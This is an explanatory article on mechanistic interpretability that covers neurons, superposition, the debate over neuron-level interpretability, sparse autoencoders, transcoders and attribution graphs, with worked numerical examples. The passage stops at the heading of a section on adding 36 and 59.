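# Decomposing neural networks into primitive computations and the components they build

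## A network's operations and what they build

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. The finished network may translate, classify images or write code, but it comes with no description of its working parts. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out how such a network computes its outputs. Much of this work is decomposition, which means splitting the network into parts that people can study more or less separately and then put back together, though researchers disagree about what the parts are.

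Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a researcher can record every weight and intermediate value in a network, and they name complexity, not opacity, as the obstacle to a theory of how networks learn. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. With a network, the hard part is deciding how to group the numbers.

### Neurons, layers and the transformer

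A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so the neuron acts as a threshold. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) work through an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. On the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87, which ReLU would leave unchanged. With a bias of −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and ReLU would output 0.

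A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs. Their weights form a matrix W, with one row per neuron, and the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs and b is the list of biases. Without the nonlinear ReLU, two successive layers would be equivalent to one layer with a single weight matrix, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda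 and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

Each transformer layer has an attention half and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) half. The MLP processes each position separately. One matrix maps the residual stream to a large set of neurons, the neurons apply a nonlinear function, and a second matrix maps their activations back to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of what it reads from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current token.

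*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small transformer with 67 million parameters. The model has four layers and a stream of 768 numbers per token. Each layer has six attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, or four neurons for each number in the stream, which is a typical ratio. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has numbers to carry their results.

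ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the single neuron a natural unit to study. The individual entries of the residual stream have no such special role, because rotating the whole space, and rotating the matrices that read from and write to it to match, would leave the network's outputs unchanged. People who study the stream therefore speak of directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, such as (1, 1) in a two-dimensional space. Reading a vector along a direction means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products, so reading (3, 2) along (1, 1) gives 5.

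### Two networks that compute the same thing

Decomposing a network means looking for the operations it performs, such as a neuron's thresholded sum, and for the inner components those operations construct. An operation that a given decomposition does not split further is a primitive computation of that decomposition. An inner component is a quantity that appears in neither the input nor the output but that later operations use.

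A small example shows both. The function XOR, or exclusive or, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single thresholded sum can compute it, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Two hidden neurons are enough, and Jurafsky and Martin give this solution:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
output = h1 − 2·h2

The operations here are two thresholded sums and a subtraction. The sums build two quantities that were not in the input. The first, h1, counts how many inputs are on, and the second, h2, is 1 only when both are on, which is the logical function AND. The last step subtracts 2 from the count if the AND is true. The hidden neurons give the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same pair of values, so the last step can treat them as one case.

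Here is another network for the same job:

d1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
d2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
output = d1 + d2

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | d1 | d2 | d1 + d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks produce the same output in every row of the table, but they compute it from different parts. No part of the second network counts the inputs or computes AND. Instead, d1 is active when x1 is on and x2 is off, and d2 is active when x2 is on and x1 is off. The inputs and outputs in the table are not enough to tell the networks apart, so finding the decomposition requires looking inside. The networks can also give different outputs for inputs outside the table. When both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

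Looking inside a network narrows the possible readings of what it computes, but may still leave more than one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a slightly larger XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, and searched all its sub-networks. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways.

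### Cutting up weights, and testing a part by removing it

One can divide a layer into neurons, or divide its weight matrix into pieces, usually rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix reads its input along one direction, which yields a single number, and writes that number along one output direction. The counting network's first weight matrix is already rank-one. Both of its neurons have the weights (1, 1), so on the input (1, 1) the matrix reads 1 + 1 = 2 and writes 2 along the direction (1, 1), giving (2, 2). The biases, 0 and −1, turn this into (2, 1), the values of h1 and h2 in the table's bottom row. Dividing this layer by neurons therefore gives two parts, while dividing the matrix gives only one, a sum to which the two neurons apply different thresholds. The difference network's first weight matrix is also rank-one, and it reads x1 − x2 and writes the result to its two neurons with opposite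 signs.

Most matrices are not rank-one, but every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, usually in infinitely many ways. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of a matrix that copies the first entry and one that copies the second. It is also half the counting network's matrix plus half the difference network's. Both sums are equally correct, so a method that decomposes weights needs some further criterion to choose between them.

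The standard test of a part is ablation, which means removing the part or turning it down and checking whether the output changes. In the counting network, setting h2 to zero changes the output on (1, 1) from 0 to 2, while halving h2 changes it to 1. On (0, 1), h2 is already zero, so removing it has no effect. Whether a part matters can therefore depend on the input. Ablation can also distinguish the two XOR networks, since removing d2 from the difference network makes the output wrong on (0, 1) but leaves it correct on (1, 1).

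This test can make neurons look dispensable when they are only cancelling each other, as h1 and h2 do in the same tiny network on the input (1, 1). Removing both leaves the output at 0, which is correct, but removing only h1 changes it to −2, and removing only h2 changes it to 2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that both parts should count as needed in such a case. Under their stricter test, a researcher must be able to remove the supposedly idle parts in any combination without changing the output.

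### What researchers ask of a decomposition

A network can be divided into parts in many ways, so researchers have tried to specify what makes a division good. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed that the parts should be faithful, minimal and simple. Bushnaq and colleagues extended the list, and they also want explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the network. Their criteria are written for parts of the weights, but they make sense for parts of any kind.

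A decomposition should match the network's outputs and also correctly describe how the network computes them. The difference network matches the counting network on all four inputs, but it is a false account of how the counting network works.

A decomposition should need only a few parts to explain the network's output on any one input. On (0, 1), for example, the counting network needs only h1. This requirement assumes that a typical network does not use all of its machinery on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and write that if a network did use all of it, there would be no separable parts to find.

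The parts should be simple. Without this condition one could declare the whole network to be a single part, perfectly faithful, and stop there.

The parts should also combine into an account of the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a hypothetical decomposition that fails this requirement. It has a separate part for each training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example. This decomposition would be a lookup table, useless on new inputs and unrelated to anything the network does internally, even though it would match every training output with only one part per input, the fewest possible.

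Meeting all four at once is difficult because more economical descriptions tend to be less accurate. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) divided the same activations in an image classifier by neuron, by position in the image, by type of detector, and into groups computed separately for each image. Dividing them by neuron kept all the detail but left tens of thousands of parts, and every coarser grouping lost information.

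### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a word names a city. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

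According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This would explain how a neuron becomes polysemantic, since with more directions than axes, a single neuron's axis picks up several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the idea in small networks trained on artificial data. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. If two are present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore suits sparse features, meaning that only a few occur on any given input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

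Researchers have taken five main approaches to dividing a network into parts. The first treats individual neurons and the connections between them as the parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues looked for readable algorithms in those connections. The second treats features as the parts and trains another network to find the directions that represent them. The third splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, chosen so that few of them matter on any one input. The fourth looks for groups of neurons that are more strongly linked to one another than to the rest of the network. The fifth changes the training itself, for example by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that the trained network is easier to decompose.

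## The view that neurons are the parts

Neurons have an advantage over every other candidate because the network already computes their activations. To get features or pieces of weights, researchers must train or optimise something further, so a critic can ask whether the resulting parts come from the network or from the method. People who take neurons as the parts also make the stronger claim that most neurons do a job a person can describe. Researchers started with that claim in image models and later largely lost faith in it, but several groups returned to it in 2026.

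### Circuits in an image model

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, sorts photographs into a thousand categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. It is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron at every position in the image, with inputs from a patch around that position. Olah and colleagues examined its neurons and followed the weights between them.

Some of the clearest cases were curve detectors in an early layer. Each responds to curved edges at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When the researchers adjusted an image's pixels to increase one detector's activation, curves appeared. The photographs that activated it most also contained curves at that orientation. As the researchers rotated a curve, one detector's activation fell and that of the detector for the next orientation rose. The weights also supported this interpretation, since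 each curve detector takes its positive input from earlier neurons that detect short lines along the curve. The researchers understood this pattern well enough to write the weights for a curve detector by hand.

A neuron in a later layer that responds to cars gets its main inputs from three neurons in the layer before, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights depend on position. Windows raise the car neuron's activation in the upper part of its patch and reduce it in the lower part, while wheels do the reverse. So the neuron responds to an upright car, and a researcher can see this from the weights without running the network. Windows, bodies and wheels are inner components that earlier neurons build and the car neuron's thresholded sum combines.

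### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The same network also contained counterexamples. Neuron 4e:55, in a late layer, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also found that the car detector's signal spread in the next layer over a set of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had stored the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. By the last layer, hardly any neurons made sense.

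*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three further reasons for doubt that came from language models: single neurons fire on several unrelated inputs, representations appear to change from one layer to the next, and no single neuron seems to hold a fact. Much of the field turned to training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

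### A second look at InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, one of the people who found the car circuit, withdrew the superposition reading of it in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata thinks neurons group concepts for reasons that people can find, and that the early researchers missed those reasons partly because their tools were weak. If the groupings were arbitrary, and a network short of neurons combined unrelated concepts merely because they do not interfere, it could do so in many almost equally good ways. Knowing one of a neuron's concepts would then reveal almost nothing about the others, and researchers would have to separate the concepts before studying the network.

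高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the cat-and-car neuron. The usual way to picture what a neuron detects is to search for the image that activates it most. That search can take shortcuts, and whiskers and fur appeared in the results because the training photographs contain so many cats and dogs. The team restricted the search to images that activate the neuron in the way real photographs do, and also looked at what lowers its activation most. They found that the neuron responds to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, flames, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, suppress it.

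This is a better hypothesis than "cats or cars" because it also accounts for the flames, the fireboat and the response to round objects.

The team similarly revised its interpretation of the dog neurons. After tracing and ablating the circuit, it concluded that these neurons detect a symmetrical object facing the camera, which is how dogs and cars often appear in photographs. The signal then goes to separate circuits for classifying dogs and cars. If the network had encoded the car in a combination of dog neurons, some later neuron should read that combination, but Cammarata reports that none does. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the kind that Olah and colleagues described.

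### Ordinary faults and recursive generalization

The deep layers of InceptionV1 really were messy, so better tools are only part of the explanation. Cammarata attributes the mess to problems in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. Designers have since changed architectures to help deep layers learn, and he argues that these changes also made neurons easier to interpret. With such improvements, and with InceptionV1's size and training data unchanged, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

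This result is the essay's strongest evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, because the improved network has no more neurons than the original, yet its last layer is readable. However, "easily interpretable" is a judgement, and the tools improved along with the architecture.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single car neuron where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. In a harsher test, which 高 also describes, he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so signals could not bypass it. All ten neurons were readable but covered more, with one replacing ten curve detectors for different angles. This is weaker evidence against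 the superposition hypothesis than it looks, because superposition suits rare features and curves occur in nearly every photograph.

Cammarata mostly explains the remaining polysemanticity by recursive generalization. During training, a neuron takes on cases related to those it already covers, then cases related to the new ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would call the neuron polysemantic, but a researcher who watches it during training can see why each step makes sense.

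A series of reasonable steps can lead a neuron to respond to very different things. 高 gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, goes on to yellow things, round things and a dog in a field of flowers, and ends up responding to broccoli. Whether that counts as one job depends on what the description is for. "Rapeseed and its relatives" would explain how the neuron came to be as it is, but would be little help in predicting that it responds to broccoli.

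The essay's claims about language models rest on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%. He contrasts this with his own 2023 project at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what an auditor accepts as "one thing". *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports praise for the essay, but also that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch.

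### What a modern neuron computes

The ReLU neuron computes one weighted sum. A neuron in most current language models computes two, the gate g and the up value u, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Engineers call this design SwiGLU. When g is large and positive, SiLU returns nearly g, and when g is large and negative, it returns nearly zero. The layer multiplies the neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream.

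| Gate g | Up value u | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 5.72 w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −5.72 w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.28 w |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | 0.28 w |

The first two rows show why Cammarata counts poles. When the gate is open, the same neuron can add w on one input and subtract it on another, and the two effects can serve different purposes. In the last two rows, the gate is nearly closed and little gets through. Even so, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the four sign combinations can have quite different functions, so a researcher may not be able to tell what a neuron is doing from the sign of its activation alone.

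A strongly active pole is simpler than the formula suggests. When the gate is well open, the activation is close to the plain product g × u, which would be 6 in the first row, and

g × u = ¼ [(u + g)² − (u − g)²].

A large positive activation therefore goes with a large sum u + g, and a large negative activation with a large difference u − g. So *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) assigns each pole a single input direction by adding or subtracting the neuron's two sets of input weights.

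### How many neurons a prediction needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. To test how many neurons the model needs at a time, the team first ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

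The 92.2% applies only to the experts that the router selects. The test did not change the shared expert, which runs on every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, instead of about 8%.

The same study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number to explain for each prediction still grows from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

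Narrower questions take far fewer neurons to answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. Keeping about 200 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons preserved almost all of its preference for the right verb. Removing those neurons instead destroyed almost all of it. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder latents were no sparser or more faithful.

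Earlier comparisons had favoured the latents, and Arora and colleagues found two reasons. First, researchers had often treated the entries of the MLP's output as the "neurons", after its second matrix has mixed the activations. Those entries have no special role, and using the activations themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Second, a better method for estimating each neuron's influence removed the rest of the latents' advantage. The connections between neurons were harder to reduce, and keeping just over 80% of the verb preference still took about 100,000 of them.

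### One neuron in a two-step answer

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Automatic tracing returned 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a capital, but of a different state. Only changing the group for the general idea of a state left the top answer unchanged.

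The most influential neuron in the capital group is number 8079 in layer 23, which acts through its negative pole. According to an automatic description written before this study, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The team ran the model on 50 questions of the same kind and multiplied this neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2. For most of the questions, changing this activation alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

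The intervention's result matches the description, which is good evidence that the neuron helps with the step from a state to its capital. But every question was about capitals, so the experiment doesn't show what else the neuron does.

### Modes, and descriptions that predict

Tigges and colleagues address the other uses of a neuron by tracing its subcircuits. For a given input, a subcircuit consists of the earlier neurons that drive the neuron and the later ones that use its output. They group a neuron's subcircuits by similarity and call each group a mode. Even inputs that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the network processes them the same way. Most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

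Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that shows why the output side matters. It adds the name "John" in response to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and questions about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible when judged from the texts that activate it, and its automatic description leaves out John, but it writes the same name in both cases.

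Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker than the claim that each neuron contributes only one concept, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

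A person can always invent a story that unites a neuron's activations, so Tigges and colleagues tested whether a description predicts anything. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, then gave the descriptions to a judge model. In the detection test, the judge used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison, since a description as loose as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most of it.

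Simulation is harder because the judge has to predict the neuron's activation token by token where it is strongly active. When the researchers replaced the real values with the predicted ones, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. In the input-synthesis test, new text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions merely listed familiar examples.

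### What the view concedes

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, with more than one meaning. They limit their claim to the activations that matter most, which they find are also the ones they can describe most precisely. Weak activations are less specific. Cammarata's examples include a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to steam engines and to sea voyages in general. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a judge could tell apart the examples that activate different units. Neurons did about as well as the latents of transcoders, which are wide, sparse substitutes for MLP layers, on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range of activations.

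In the later layers of the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, roughly half or more of all latent activations in the transcoders came from latents that closely matched single neurons. Training could have settled on any direction, so these matches are strong support for neurons, and they come from a method that people adopted because they distrusted neurons. But in early layers, such matches were often rare. Neurons also did badly on two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder latent responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of 1,500 cases, and the best-matching neuron in almost none.

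Even a readable neuron may be too small a unit. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect, but removing all six substantially changes most of the predictions, so ablating them one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them mattered.

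Shilov and colleagues did most of this work at Goodfire, as did Cammarata and Tigges. One of their co-authors, Lucius Bushnaq, works mainly on decomposing weights instead. Goodfire publishes both the fullest defence of the view that neurons are the parts and the leading work on a rival view.

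## The view that learned features are the parts

People who take features as the parts assume that a network represents a property of its input, such as the text being about Texas, as a direction in the space of activations. They also assume that it matters little how many neurons contribute to that direction. For example, the six neurons that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an" each add a vector to the residual stream. Later layers receive only the sum of these vectors, so people who hold this view study such sums.

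The transformer architecture gives this view some support. Attention heads have no neurons, but they read and write directions in the residual stream just as MLP layers do, so directions can describe the whole transformer. If the superposition hypothesis is right, there are also too few neurons for each property to have its own.

Stronger support comes from experiments in which researchers change a few directions and get the behaviour they predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 learned features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then suppressed the features for "opposite" and added features for "synonym" found with an English prompt. Each time, the model gave a synonym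 in the language of the prompt. The answer changed only once the added features were about four times as active as on an ordinary synonym prompt, so the experiment pushed the model well outside its normal range.

### The sparse autoencoder

To find such directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations at one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write its two halves as

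f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list f, with one entry per latent, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. McDougall and colleagues use "latent" for what the autoencoder learned, to distinguish it from the features the model is thought to have.

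For example, take x = (3, 4, 2) and a dictionary of four directions, one more than the number of entries in x. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the encoder and decoder use the same directions, and let the biases be zero. The function σ is JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold (here 1) and otherwise sets it to zero.

| Latent | Direction | Reading of x | After the threshold | Adds to x̂ |
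|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 | (3, 4, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0, 2) |
| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| D | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.8 | 0 | nothing |

Two dictionary entries reconstruct x exactly. D's reading of 0.8 comes only from its overlap with A and B, and the threshold removes it.

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the thresholds to make this loss small over many activation vectors:

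loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and λ is the penalty for each active latent. With λ = 1, using both A and B gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2. Dropping B would leave an error of 2² = 4 and give a loss of 4 + 1 = 5, so B stays. With λ = 5, keeping both gives a loss of 0 + 10 = 10, and dropping B gives a lower loss of 4 + 5 = 9. Whoever chooses λ therefore decides how much detail the dictionary leaves out.

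The first sparse autoencoders used a different penalty, λ times the sum of the latents' values. That penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be active. For latent A alone, minimising (5 − a)² + λa gives a = 5 − λ/2, which is 4.5 instead of 5 when λ = 1. Another design, TopK, needs no penalty because it keeps the K largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero.

The training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers work out what a latent stands for after training, from the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes. McDougall and colleagues automated the check by having a language model write an explanation of a latent, then use it to pick out the texts that activate the latent from a shuffled list. Rarely active latents scored somewhat better. The team also warns that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. The latents depend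 on the dictionary's size and on the training run.

### Standing in for a layer

A sparse autoencoder describes what the stream contains at one point, but not how the model computed it. It may show that a latent for Texas is active early in a model and one for Austin is active later, but the MLP layers in between are still described only as neurons. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce the layer's output, so its latents can take the place of the layer's neurons.

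This makes connections easy to calculate. Once a researcher holds the attention patterns and a few scaling factors fixed, everything between one transcoder latent and a later one is addition and multiplication by constants, so a single number gives the direct effect of the first on the second.

A transcoder is trained to match a layer's output, whether or not it uses the same computation as the layer. It could therefore compute that output differently, just as the difference network computes its output differently from the counting network. For this reason, people test what they find with transcoders by intervening on the original model.

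Researchers have changed the design in several ways. A skip transcoder adds a matrix that runs straight from input to output, so the latents don't have to reproduce the linear part of what the layer does. Anthropic's interpretability research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes a variant from July 2025 called the sparse mixture of linear transforms. Each of its active units applies a small linear transformation to its input, whereas an ordinary latent can only write more or less of one fixed direction.

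The variant behind the best-known results is the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used to study Anthropic's models. Several layers may each contribute to one feature, and separate transcoders would then represent it several times over. A cross-layer latent reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers k up to ℓ:

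ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k

Here a_k is the list of latent activations at layer k. A cross-layer transcoder is large because every pair of layers needs its own decoder matrix. A model with 17 MLP layers needs 153 of them instead of 17. Ameisen and colleagues trained one with up to 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model, and Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

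### The replacement model and its errors

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions gives a replacement model, made of latents and the original attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often this model's most likely next token matched the original's. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, it matched 50% of the time. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement whose top prediction differs half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Small errors in early layers also feed into later ones and grow.

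So the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record, at every layer and token, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. If the real output is (3, 4, 2) and the transcoder gives (3, 4, 1.7), the difference is (0, 0, 0.3). They add these differences to the transcoder outputs as fixed error terms. They also hold each attention head's pattern (how much weight it gives each token) and the factors by which the model rescales the stream at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt.

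This exact match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would make any transcoder match. The error terms are unexplained, so their size indicates how much of the computation the latents miss.

### How to compute an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents at each token, the vectors of the input tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source s to a later latent t has the value

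A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is how much t's encoder picks up from each unit of s, added up over every route through the stream and the attention heads. To get these weights, a program works backwards from t through the fixed model.

The edges into a latent add up to its total input before the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent which promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a Texas latent (activation 4, weight 0.5), 1.5 from a latent for naming capitals, 0.3 from various others and −0.2 from an error term. Its total input is 3.6, and each source's share is exact. Few methods of assigning credit in a neural network give exact shares, and this one does so only because everything nonlinear is held fixed.

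Each token has roughly a hundred active latents, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by estimating how much each node and edge influences the output, directly or through others, and keeping the most influential. Their usual settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. The researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

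Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows only what information a head moved from one token to another, not why the head attended where it did. In the French version of the "opposite of small" prompt, a crucial step apparently worked by changing where heads attend, and the graph does not show it. In July 2025 Anthropic published a method that adds attention patterns to the graphs.

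Lindsey and colleagues say that they got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published come from those successes.

### From Dallas to Austin, node by node

One of the successes involves a question that Arora and colleagues later used to study neurons. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin.

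In the graph, the input token "Dallas" activates latents for Dallas, which have positive edges to a group for Texas. The token "capital" activates latents for capitals, which feed a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. Both groups have positive edges to latents that raise the score of the output token "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the Texas group is a clear example of an inner component. The graph also showed some shortcut reasoning alongside this two-step route.

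To test this, Lindsey and colleagues set each group in the original model to a negative multiple of its normal activation, a stronger change than removing it. They had chosen the groups and labels beforehand. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and Austin groups but left the say-a-capital group largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capital group weakened the say-a-capital group but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they suppressed the say-a-capital group, the model no longer answered with a capital.

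Some of the agreement inside the model is automatic. The intervention holds the early layers at set values, so direct effects within those layers are bound to match the graph. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. In the best of these tests, they suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and added the California latents from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce. When they swapped in places that were not US states, the change sometimes had to be larger, perhaps because those latents fit the circuit less well.

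The Texas step seems to be there whether one looks for it with latents or with neurons, which Arora and colleagues used in a different model.

### Adding 36 and 59

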